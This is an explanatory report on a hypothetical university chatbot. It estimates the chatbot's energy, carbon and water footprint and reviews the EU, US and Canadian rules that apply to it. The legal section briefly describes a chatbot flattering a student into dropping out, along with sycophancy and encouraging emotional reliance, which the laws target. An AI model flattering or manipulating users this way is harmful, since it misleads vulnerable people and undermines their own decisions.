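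If every prompt needed ten times the computation, the university would use 57.6 MWh a year. Carbon and water would also rise tenfold. On Google's figures, they would reach 7.2 tonnes and 62,400 litres. On the grid that emits 400 g per kWh, electricity alone would account for 23 tonnes of carbon. Whether prompts need that much computation may depend on whether the chat page has reasoning switched on by default. If it does, a student who asks how to cite a website could use as much energy as one who asks for a proof.

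Long documents also increase energy use. Bahi's figures are 2.9 Wh for a question about a text of about 10,000 tokens and 40 Wh for a question about a text of about 100,000 tokens, though the second rests on a single estimate. A student who uploads a whole textbook to ask about one chapter could use more than 100 times the energy of an ordinary question.

Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more energy than single prompts. Bahi estimates 150 Wh for one coding agent task, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. If 1,000 computing students each gave an agent one task a week for 40 weeks, they would use 6 MWh, slightly more than all 24 million prompts at Google's rate. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* contrasts the reassuringly small figures that companies gave for a prompt in 2025 with the enormous total that data centres use. Energy-intensive tasks like these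 probably explain part of the difference.

The agent estimates are also the least reliable. They are based on two people's records of their own work and on assumptions about how much energy re-reading uses. At each step, an agent re-reads its earlier inputs and outputs, and the system stores a version of this material to save computation. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that re-reading made up 94.8% of the tokens in coding-agent sessions. No supplier discloses how much energy it uses. One analysis in Bahi's collection assumes 39 Wh per million re-read tokens, against 390 Wh per million new ones. On these figures, the re-reading in a session of ten million tokens would use about 370 Wh. Counting those tokens as new would give about 3,700 Wh, and ignoring them would give zero.

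A deployment's energy use includes its failed attempts. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a study that divided the energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. On the same tasks, agents used about four times as much energy per success as a single request to a model. Agents used less than the single request when they could call a tool instead of generating a long text, so an agent that looks up a timetable might use less energy than a chatbot that writes three paragraphs about it.

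The table below shows an invented mix of uses for the university, with Bahi's central figure for each use. The first four rows add up to the 24 million prompts, and the agent tasks and videos are additional.

| Use | Number a year | Energy each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21.6 million | 0.34 Wh | 7.3 MWh |
| Reasoning answers | 1.2 million | 4.7 Wh | 5.6 MWh |
| Questions about long documents | 960,000 | 2.9 Wh | 2.8 MWh |
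| Images | 240,000 | 1.2 Wh | 0.3 MWh |
| Agent tasks | 40,000 | 150 Wh | 6.0 MWh |
| Short videos | 10,000 | 124 Wh | 1.2 MWh |

The total is about 23 MWh, four times the first estimate, and short answers account for less than a third of it. The video figure could be far off, since the estimates behind it range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. Much of that range depends on video length and picture quality. According to Aczel and colleagues, halving both the width and the height of a video cuts its energy by about 94%.

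### What to ask a supplier

The best answer a supplier could give is a monthly energy total for the university's own account, because the university would then need no assumptions about typical prompts. Failing that, it should ask for:

- the mean energy per prompt for the exact model in the contract, with separate figures for reasoning, long documents, images and agent tasks;
- the measurement boundary, including whether it covers idle machines, cooling, training and the manufacture of hardware;
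- carbon by both the location-based and market-based methods, with embodied emissions shown separately;
- water for cooling and for generating electricity, and the places where the data centres are;
- the date of the figures, the method, and the name of anyone outside the company who checked them.

The university should also check whether the supplier reports water withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a data centre takes in, and consumption is the part it doesn't return. Google publishes its consumption, which is about 80% of what it withdraws, so its withdrawal figure would be a quarter higher.

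Mistral AI argues that developers could be required to publish the total impact of training a model and the added impact of each response. It also suggests that public bodies include a model's size and efficiency in their buying criteria. Mistral makes relatively small models, so it might benefit from such criteria, but larger models do generally use more energy to produce the same answer.

The date matters because these figures quickly become inaccurate. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The university's supplier may have become more efficient since its figures were produced, or may have moved everyone to a larger model that reasons before every answer. The contract should therefore require new figures whenever the supplier changes the model or its default settings.

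### When the supplier doesn't answer

Many suppliers will provide no usage figures. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had published figures per query. The university can still make an estimate, and a wide range is better than a blank line because readers tend to take a blank as zero.

The quickest method is to use published ranges. Bahi gives 0.16 to 0.99 Wh for a short chat answer, so 24 million answers would use 3.8 to 23.8 MWh. The university should then add its heavier uses separately, as in the table above.

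A second method starts from tokens, which the university can often count from its bills even if the supplier doesn't disclose energy use. The analysis that assumes 390 Wh per million new tokens also assumes 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At these rates, a 300-token question and a 400-token answer would use about 0.9 Wh, and the year's total would be 21.5 MWh. This estimate is near the top of the published range, probably in part because the rates come from work with coding agents.

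The university could also measure an open model of similar ability. University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes free software for doing this and an online leaderboard of results. *From votes to a leaderboard*, from the French government site compar:IA, lists average energy per 1,000 tokens for many models. If a result covers only the chips, multiplying it by 1.72 adds the energy used by the rest of the data centre, based on the proportions Google found. The corrected figure may still be too low. When Bahi applied the same correction to Google's chip-only figure of 0.10 Wh, he got 0.17 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh, because the chip-only figure came from unusually efficient data centres.

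To estimate carbon emissions, the university can use the carbon intensity of the grid where the data centre is located, or the national figure if it knows only the country. If it doesn't know the country, it can calculate one total for a low-carbon grid and another for a high-carbon one. It should record each assumption beside the result and note that the supplier was asked and did not reply. The missing figure matters little if the university would make the same decision at either end of the range, but otherwise the university has good reason to insist on an answer before it signs the contract.

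## Judging whether the environmental cost is acceptable

With the hypothetical mix of short answers, reasoning, long documents, agent tasks and video, the university's chatbot uses about 23 MWh of electricity a year. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2e per kWh, that produces about 9 tonnes of CO2e, roughly as much as five to nine lecturers each taking one long-haul return flight. People who accept these figures can still disagree about whether they matter, because some compare them with the impact of a person's other activities and others with the growth of the AI industry.

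### One person's prompts

The blogger Andy Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, emphatically rejects the idea that people should limit their use of chatbots for the sake of the climate. The programmer Simon Willison, in *A cheat sheet for why using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, quotes Masley's suggestion that anyone who wants to send 40 prompts can end a shower one second early.

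The comparison is also sound for water. A shower running at nine litres a minute uses 150 mL a second, and 40 text prompts use about 170 mL on the United Nations University's figures, so ending the shower just over a second early would offset them. On Mistral AI's much higher figure, it would have to end 12 seconds early. Willison (2025) reports Masley's calculation that making one T-shirt takes as much water as 1.3 million prompts. By that measure, all the university's prompts for a year would use as much water as making 18 T-shirts.

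Carbon gives a similar picture. Each of the 24,000 weekly users accounts for about 1 kWh a year, and the resulting emissions are about what a petrol car produces in two or three kilometres. Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, looked at the numbers herself and told her readers that she had stopped worrying, according to Willison (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*

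Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's energy use, argues the opposite in ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog, here's what you can do* (2026). She thinks AI is working against efforts to cut emissions, and says a vegan who recycles but uses ChatGPT for multiplication is going against their own habits. She also objects that technology companies are adding generative AI to existing products, so users get it without asking. Kaveh Madani, one of the United Nations University researchers, advises people to avoid AI whenever they can.

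The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Masley asks how much one person's prompts add, and in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad for the environment* he treats AI's wider impact as a separate matter. Luccioni and Madani are concerned with where the whole industry is heading. A calculation in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), partly supports both positions. Ten billion prompts a day, four times ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 3.6 million MWh, a year even at 1 Wh each, which is a high estimate. That is less than 1% of what data centres use, so nearly all the demand would remain if everyone gave up text chatbots. IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video and agents, but the companies that publish figures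 per prompt have not disclosed how they will divide their capacity among these uses.

Luccioni's advice to look up recipes and shop hours without AI therefore concerns some of the uses of AI that need the least energy. Her complaint about products that include AI by default seems more important, because a default can change billions of interactions at once.

### The worldwide totals

The table gives the main estimates for 2025 and projections for 2030. The water rows count only the water needed to generate electricity.

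| | 2025 (estimated) | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, IEA | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres, IEA | About 140 TWh | 465 TWh |
| All data centres, Aczel and colleagues | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| AI work only, Aczel and colleagues | 93 TWh | 378 TWh |
| Water for all data centres, Aczel and colleagues | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Water for AI work, Aczel and colleagues | 0.9 trillion litres | 3.7 trillion litres |

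The 140 TWh is an inference from IEA's other figures. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, puts growth in electricity use at conventional data centres at 40% by 2030, which implies that AI-focused ones use about 140 TWh today. IEA counts whole sites built around AI chips, whereas Aczel and colleagues count AI work wherever it runs. AI's share of data-centre electricity in 2025 was therefore between 20% and 30%, and the rest went to uses such as video streaming and online shopping.

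Even the 2025 column contains estimates rather than worldwide meter readings. IEA calculates consumption from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. Both organisations also give 415 TWh for 2024, so they may well be using the same data, which makes their agreement about 2030 weaker confirmation than it looks. The projections depend on how fast companies can get chips, transformers and grid connections. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that shortages make much faster growth before 2030 less likely, despite booming investment, but that demand could exceed IEA's central projection after that.

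Carbon projections differ more. Aczel and colleagues estimate that all data centres will emit 189 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025 and 399 million in 2030. Both figures work out to 422 g per kWh of electricity used, so the forecast assumes that the world's power stations get no cleaner. The IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of the world's emissions from electricity.

Estimates of water use are even less certain. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) puts AI's water use in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, below Aczel and colleagues' figure. De Vries-Gao had to infer AI's share from the general performance of data centres because operators don't report it separately. Only three of 11 large technology companies disclose their data centres' total electricity use, according to EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data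 center environmental costs*. Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030* reports the consultancy Rystad Energy's projection for all data centres, which is a fourteenth of the United Nations University's. Anyone quoting a worldwide total should say whether it includes water used by power stations.

### Strain in one place

Data centres used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but the IEA puts their share at 20% to 30% in some of the regions where they cluster. Ireland is one of the best-documented cases because its figures come from electricity meters. Aczel and colleagues report that data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, when they used more than all urban households combined. The grid operator, EirGrid, paused approvals for new connections around Dublin.

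The Irish figure covers every kind of computing, and much of the growth came before ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure AI's effect. It does show how a load that looks small worldwide can use up the spare capacity of one city's grid. Masley calls the alarm about local impacts a panic in *AI and the environment*, an index of his posts. That may be fair where power and water are plentiful, but global averages don't show whether a particular town has enough of either.

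Forecasts can't settle whether the environmental impact is acceptable either. A Microsoft data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands consumed about 84 million litres of water in 2021, according to Aczel and colleagues, although earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed the water use ever since. If the university's supplier ran the chatbot from a similar site, cooling would take around 25,000 litres a year, or 0.03% of the site's total. The farmers would not notice if the university left, but they would still have reason to ask every customer why it had to be served from there.

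### When cheaper computing leads to more of it

The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal in England had led people to burn more of it. AI may be following the same pattern. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. The number of tasks would have to grow 15-fold for total use to rise by half while the energy per task fell to a tenth.

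Lower costs may not have caused all of that growth, because the tools also improved, companies promoted them heavily, and many people tried them for the first time. A rebound is only the part of the growth caused by lower costs, and the totals don't show how large that part was.

Prices can also change independently of energy use, since competition or cheaper chips can lower a price without saving any electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The energy required may not have fallen as fast, but customers respond to the price, so the estimate is a reason to expect them to use AI more.

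The university can measure its own rebound. Short answers use 7.3 MWh a year in the invented mix. If an update halves the energy used per answer, the university should save about 3.7 MWh a year. If students respond by asking for 50% more short answers, it saves only 1.8 MWh. Half the expected saving is lost, which is a rebound of 50%. If students ask for more than twice as many, the university uses more electricity than before the update.

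New features are a more likely cause of a large increase. If agent tasks became so cheap that the university let all 24,000 weekly users run one a week, at 150 Wh each, the tasks would use 144 MWh a year, six times what the whole service uses now. Even at the IEA's indicative figure of 50 Wh, which counts only the AI chips, they would use 48 MWh. Aczel and colleagues recommend that organisations set a budget in tokens or kilowatt-hours. With an annual limit of 25 MWh, for instance, the university would have to decide whether weekly agent tasks were worth having before it switched them on.

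### Emissions that AI might prevent

AI can also save energy, for example by adjusting the controls of a steelworks or finding faults in a power grid. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is more than three times the electricity that all data centres are likely to use in 2030, which is about 3.4 EJ.

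The 13 EJ saving is only potential and depends on companies and governments removing obstacles such as a shortage of digital skills. The IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, the extra activity could add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand by 2035. The upper end of that range would more than cancel the saving. The saving would also come from software used in places such as steelworks, so a supplier that cites the 13 EJ when selling a study assistant to a university is taking credit for different software.

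A claim that the chatbot itself saves emissions needs a baseline, which here is what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose the supplier says that students asked 20,000 questions from home instead of travelling to campus, and that each journey would have released 1 kg of CO2e, for a saving of 20 tonnes. The university surveys the students and finds that only 5% of the questions would have led to a separate journey. Most students would have asked a friend, waited until their next lecture or not bothered. The saving falls to one tonne, and would be smaller still if the students would have travelled on buses that ran anyway.

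The university should next check for double counting. Its transport office may already have claimed that tonne for a home-study scheme, and the bus company may have claimed it for a new timetable. Each can describe its part in the change, but the university should subtract the tonne only once from its total. It should also compare the tonne with the emissions from running the chatbot, about 9 tonnes in this example, and report both figures so that readers can see the footprint even if the savings are overestimated.

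### Whose footprint is it?

The simplest way to divide responsibility among customers is in proportion to their use. If the university sends one ten-thousandth of a data centre's prompts, adjusted for how demanding they are, it is responsible for one ten-thousandth of the electricity, water and hardware. The shares add up to the data centre's total, so this method suits annual reporting.

The university's average share may differ from its marginal effect, which is what changes because of its decision. One more customer may use servers that would otherwise stand idle. But suppose the operator builds a new server hall for every 5,000 customers of this size. The university then has a one in 5,000 chance of triggering construction, so its expected effect is one five-thousandth of a hall, the same as its average share. This is a good reply to Masley's view that, for the climate, little things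 don't add up, because they can add up on average even if most individual decisions change nothing.

The IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. While shortages keep operators from building faster, a new customer may partly displace other customers instead of adding to total use, so the customer's marginal environmental effect could be smaller than the average share. Over a longer period, the extra revenue gives operators a reason to expand.

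The university's influence as a buyer is a third way to think about its responsibility, and could matter more than its own consumption. Suppose the supplier has 1,000 customers of this size, each using 23 MWh a year, and the university persuades it to adopt a default that saves 5%. That would save 1,150 MWh a year, 50 times the university's own use. A 2% chance of success would therefore save as much, on average, as cancelling the chatbot. The saving doesn't belong in the university's carbon account, because several customers may have asked for the same change, but the chance of achieving it should affect how the university spends its time. A group of universities buying together would have a better chance of persuading the supplier than one alone.

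### What the university can change

The next table estimates the effect of six changes on the invented mix. Each saving assumes that the university makes only that change.

| Change | Assumption | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only on request | Three-quarters of reasoning answers become short answers | 3.9 MWh |
| A smaller model for easy questions | Half the short answers use a sixth of the energy | 3.1 MWh |
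| Shorter replies by default | Energy per short answer falls by 25% | 1.8 MWh |
| Fewer agent tasks | A quarter of the tasks turn out to be unnecessary | 1.5 MWh |
| No AI for simple look-ups | Ordinary web pages replace a fifth of short answers | 1.5 MWh |
| Lower-resolution video | Videos have half the width and half the height | 1.2 MWh |

The savings overlap, since shortening a reply saves less energy when it comes from a small model. Together they would roughly halve the total, to about 12 MWh. The one-sixth figure in the second row comes from the IEA's comparison of two open models, which used 0.05 and 0.31 Wh per answer, counting only the chips' energy use. The 25% figure comes from an illustration by Aczel and colleagues in which replies are 30% shorter, so a real service could save more or less.

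Some of these changes could make the chatbot worse. A smaller model may save no energy if a student has to ask six times to get the right answer, and a wrong answer about medicines could do far more harm than saving the electricity would prevent. The university should repeat its safety tests on any smaller model and keep distressed students' conversations on the model that handles them best. The energy saved by answering look-up questions without the chatbot depends on what replaces it. A page of library opening hours uses very little energy, but Aczel and colleagues note that analysts often assume 0.3 Wh for a conventional web search, nearly as much as a short chatbot answer.

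Reasoning has the largest potential effect because a supplier could switch it on for everyone. If all 21.6 million short answers became reasoning answers, the university would use an extra 94 MWh a year, far more than every change in the table would save. The IEA's figures for one open model show an even steeper rise, from 0.05 Wh without reasoning to 7.6 Wh with it. A contract term requiring the university's consent before the supplier changes this default could matter more than any other environmental term.

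Even if students send the same number of prompts, the location of the data centre can affect carbon emissions more than all six changes together. Aczel and colleagues report that electricity's carbon footprint is 18% below the world average in the United States and about 90% below it in Sweden. On those averages, moving the university's 23 MWh from an American data centre to a Swedish one would cut emissions from about 8 tonnes to 1 tonne. But the water used to generate the electricity would rise from at most 131,000 litres to about 480,000, because Sweden relies heavily on hydropower.

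Both changes may matter less than they appear to. Swedish electricity that goes to a data centre can't replace fossil power in a neighbouring country, so global emissions may fall by less than 7 tonnes. And a litre that evaporates from a northern reservoir probably does less harm than one taken from a town during a drought. The university should check local water supplies before it treats the higher water figure as a reason to avoid a Swedish data centre.

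Cooling involves a similar trade-off. According to Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst*, dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water for every kWh the computers use but takes an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kWh of electricity. Generating that extra electricity takes 3 to 7 litres, based on Aczel and colleagues' world average for water use in power generation. Dry cooling could therefore raise total water use and still be the right choice in a dry town, if the power station is somewhere wetter.

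The contract can also cover how efficiently the supplier runs its data centres. The IEA reports that older data centres use 50% to 70% as much energy for cooling and other overheads as for computing, while the best large ones use 10% to 20%. Moving the same work from a typical older site to an efficient one would cut its total energy use by about a quarter. After Middenmeer, the university also has good reason to ask for metered water use at the actual site instead of a forecast.

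On these numbers, the environmental impact of a mostly text-based study assistant looks acceptable. If the campus uses 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, the chatbot adds about 0.02%, and the sustainability office could probably save more electricity by replacing a few old laboratory freezers. That judgement would change if students began making videos or running agents every week, or if the supplier served them from a place short of water or power, since a supplier with several sites can often avoid this by using another one.

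## What laws, standards and official assessment forms require

The university can decide how much electricity a study assistant may use, but it must obey the law. Lawmakers and standards bodies have already made some of the judgements about acceptable risk. Most of their documents mention protecting people's health or the environment, but the duties they set out are much narrower. The wellbeing duties mainly concern children or severe harm, and the environmental duties are mostly paperwork.

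### Bans and definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers organisations that supply AI systems or use them in their work. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended text. Article 1 lists environmental protection alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also defines risk the way safety engineers do.

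Under the Act, a "provider" supplies a system and a "deployer" uses one. The university would normally be a deployer. But anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name counts as a provider, even if they charge nothing. A university that builds a chat page on a bought model under its own name may therefore be both. It would then have to make sure students know they are talking to an AI, under transparency rules that have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

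The ban most relevant to wellbeing has applied since February 2025. It prohibits systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

Suppose the chatbot flatters a student into dropping out. If she has saved the conversation, she may be able to show how it influenced her. Showing that the technique was "purposefully manipulative" would be harder, because training on users' ratings can produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful objectives, which helps her case, but lawyers could still argue over the word "purposefully".

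A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. Significant harm is again a condition. A 17-year-old might qualify, as might a student whose depression counts as a disability. Loneliness is not listed, though a court could perhaps treat it as a social situation. Neither ban is likely to help a student who just gradually sees less of her friends.

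The Act could also restrict the university's own safeguards. It bans systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and a detector for distressed students might count as one. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a detector that analyses typed messages is probably lawful. If it analysed students' tone of voice, the university would have to rely on the safety exception.

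Two new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). One covers "nudification", meaning realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the bans by supplying a system designed to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it without much technical work. The bans also come close to setting a legal standard for misuse safeguards, which must account for foreseeable misuse and correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material. A text-only study assistant is unaffected, but a university that added an image generator under its own name might have to meet the provider's standard.

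The Act links the environment and health most closely in its definition of a serious incident, which includes death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment, whether direct or indirect. The definition requires an incident or a malfunction, so a data centre that takes a dry town's water every day while working as designed would probably not count.

The definition also matters less for a study assistant than it appears to. Freshfields explains that the general duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, and that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to inform the Commission's AI Office. If a student died after confiding in the chatbot, the university might have no duty under the Act to report it, but the model's developer might have one.

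### High-risk systems and energy records

In education, the Act's high-risk category includes systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes or monitor tests for cheating. A chatbot that explains statistics is outside this category, but it could fall within it if lecturers used it to mark coursework, or if it scored students' answers and used the scores to choose what they studied next.

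A public university would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before deploying a high-risk system. An impact assessment is a documented procedure for identifying and judging a system's effects before and during use. A fundamental rights impact assessment must describe who the system could harm and in what ways, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, but it has no heading for energy or water.

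None of this applies yet. According to Leaseurope, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months, but warns that "the AI Act was delayed" is a misleading summary because the EU also added bans and rolled back nothing already in force. The warning is fair, but the claim that nothing was rolled back is slightly overstated. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

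The Act's most concrete environmental duty requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, though many open models are exempt. Regulators can request this record, but customers have no right to see it. The form in the EU's code of practice for these developers covers the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but for inference it covers only the amount of computation, measured on a benchmark. It omits water and hardware manufacturing. Even if the university's supplier shared the form, the university could not use it to fill the gaps in its own estimate.

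The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct on energy-efficient design and use, and on preventing harm to vulnerable people. A developer can ignore these codes without penalty, although a university could require its supplier to sign one.

### Chatbot laws in California and New York

According to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, 12 American states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026. New York and California passed two of the earliest, and both added stricter ones this autumn.

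New York's first law has applied to "AI companions" since 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an operator to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

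Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system that remembers past sessions to personalise its replies, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A study assistant would probably not meet the second condition. The law also excludes tools designed and marketed mainly for research or technical assistance.

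California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exemptions for some single-purpose tools (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). Many general chatbots could meet that description. Operators must have a crisis protocol and publish its details. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Unlike New York's law, SB 243 allows private lawsuits.

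From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service. The reports' other contents include a description of the operator's protocols, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. These reports could give outsiders regular figures for the first time, though a rise in referrals might reflect better detection as easily as more distress.

California's new law on children's use of companion chatbots, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to assess the risks of a new or substantially changed companion chatbot before releasing it, and to reduce those risks. By default, a child may use the chatbot for up to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop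 the chatbot from using disproportionate flattery, discouraging breaks or encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. Larger operators will also need independent audits.

These provisions treat sycophancy and emotional reliance as safety hazards, at least for children. The risk assessment has a higher threshold, counting psychological harm only if it is severe, and does not cover environmental harm.

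Under California's chatbot law, when a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, an operator can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that conversations with the chatbot led to the child's death or serious self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a slightly stronger requirement, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

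SB 1119 deletes SB 243's reminders for minors, and Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January. Children in California will apparently have neither the old reminders nor the new limits for the first half of 2027, unless something else covers that period.

Adam's Law exempts universities that offer a companion chatbot "exclusively for use in educational settings". It is unclear whether that covers a student confiding in the study assistant from her bed at night. The exemption doesn't extend to SB 243, so a university would still need a crisis protocol if its chatbot met the definition of a companion.

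New York went further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, which includes nearly every chatbot. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics. Most study assistants can, so a private university in New York with a few 17-year-old first-years should probably assume that the law applies to it. It is less clear whether the law applies to state universities.

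Some of the twelve features are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm or secrecy, but others are normal in a study assistant. The chatbot must not imply that it has a professional relationship with a minor, which could rule out calling itself a tutor. It must not present outputs as its personal opinions or engage in "flattery or sycophancy", terms the law doesn't define. It also must not use anything personal that the user said more than twelve hours earlier. That protects privacy, but if a 17-year-old mentioned suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot could not take them into account on Wednesday.

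Supporters see the law's breadth as a strength. Jim Steyer of the campaign group Common Sense Media called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that some categories are so broad that it is hard to see "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious university might keep under-18s out until the attorney general issues rules, because penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

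The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover the study assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | In force | Yes, but only for significant harm |
| EU duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | In force | Yes |
| EU ban on nudification | In force since 2 December | Only if it makes or edits images |
| EU high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if it marks, selects or monitors students |
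| New York's crisis protocol and reminders | In force | Probably not |
| California's SB 243 | In force; annual reports from July 2027 | Possibly |
| New York's twelve unsafe features | From 1 January 2027 | Probably, for students under 18 |
| California's Adam's Law | Mostly from July 2027 | No, if use is exclusively educational |

### Voluntary standards

Standards cover more than the laws do, partly because they are voluntary. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers possible harms to people, organisations and ecosystems, which here include financial systems and supply chains as well as natural resources and the planet. The framework's description of a safe system closely follows the engineers' definition.

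NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. One item under "measure" is to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing the model. It sets no unit, limit or measurement boundary, so an organisation could satisfy it with even a careless sentence. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks, including environmental impacts and a category on how people relate to AI systems, which covers over-reliance and "emotional entanglement".

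In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from the AI Risk Management Framework. Contracts that require following the framework should therefore name the edition.

*ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) is an international standard for AI impact assessments. It gives guidance on when to do one, who should take part and how to record the results. The assessment covers benefits and harms to individuals, groups and societies, including environmental effects, and considers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The standard suits the university's chatbot better than most of the laws because it isn't limited to high-risk systems or companion chatbots. But it contains only recommendations and leaves each organisation to decide which impacts are too great.

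### Filling in Canada's form

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before they use automation to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit. Departments publish the results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth about 170 points, and 41 about mitigation. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

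| Level | Score | Typical impact | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | Few beyond the basic rules |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Review by an outside expert, with the findings published; a plain-language notice |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Also a human final decision, staff training, backup plans and approval by the head of the department |
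| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | Also wider expert review and approval by the Treasury Board |

The official descriptions of the levels cover effects on rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health or wellbeing, economic interests, and the sustainability of an ecosystem. A Canadian official therefore has to consider wellbeing and the environment even for fairly routine software.

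The university isn't a federal department and its chatbot makes no administrative decisions, but it could still use the form as an exercise. These invented scores illustrate a possible result.

| Part of the form | Answers that raise the score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Some students are vulnerable; the press is interested | 9 |
| System | The tool analyses and generates text | 4 |
| Algorithm | The supplier keeps the model secret, and nobody can fully explain its replies | 6 |
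| Decision | Advice may touch on health | 1 |
| Impact | Moderate effects on wellbeing, possibly lasting months | 16 |
| Data | Personal information, in free text, passes through an outside company | 25 |
| Total | | 61 |

The total is 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. Enough mitigation lowers the score to 52 points, or about 31%, which is still Level II. The university would have to get an outside expert to review the system, publish the findings and tell students in plain language how it works. None of this would be very expensive, and the expert might notice something the project team missed.

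If the university let the chatbot decide which students get hardship grants, that might add 15 points, because the stakes are higher, the software replaces human judgement, and a refusal could affect a student for years. Connecting the chatbot to student records and the finance system might add another 12. The total would be 88 points, or 52%, which is Level III. A person would then have to make the final decision on each grant, and the head of the institution would have to approve the system, both of which are sensible requirements for grants.

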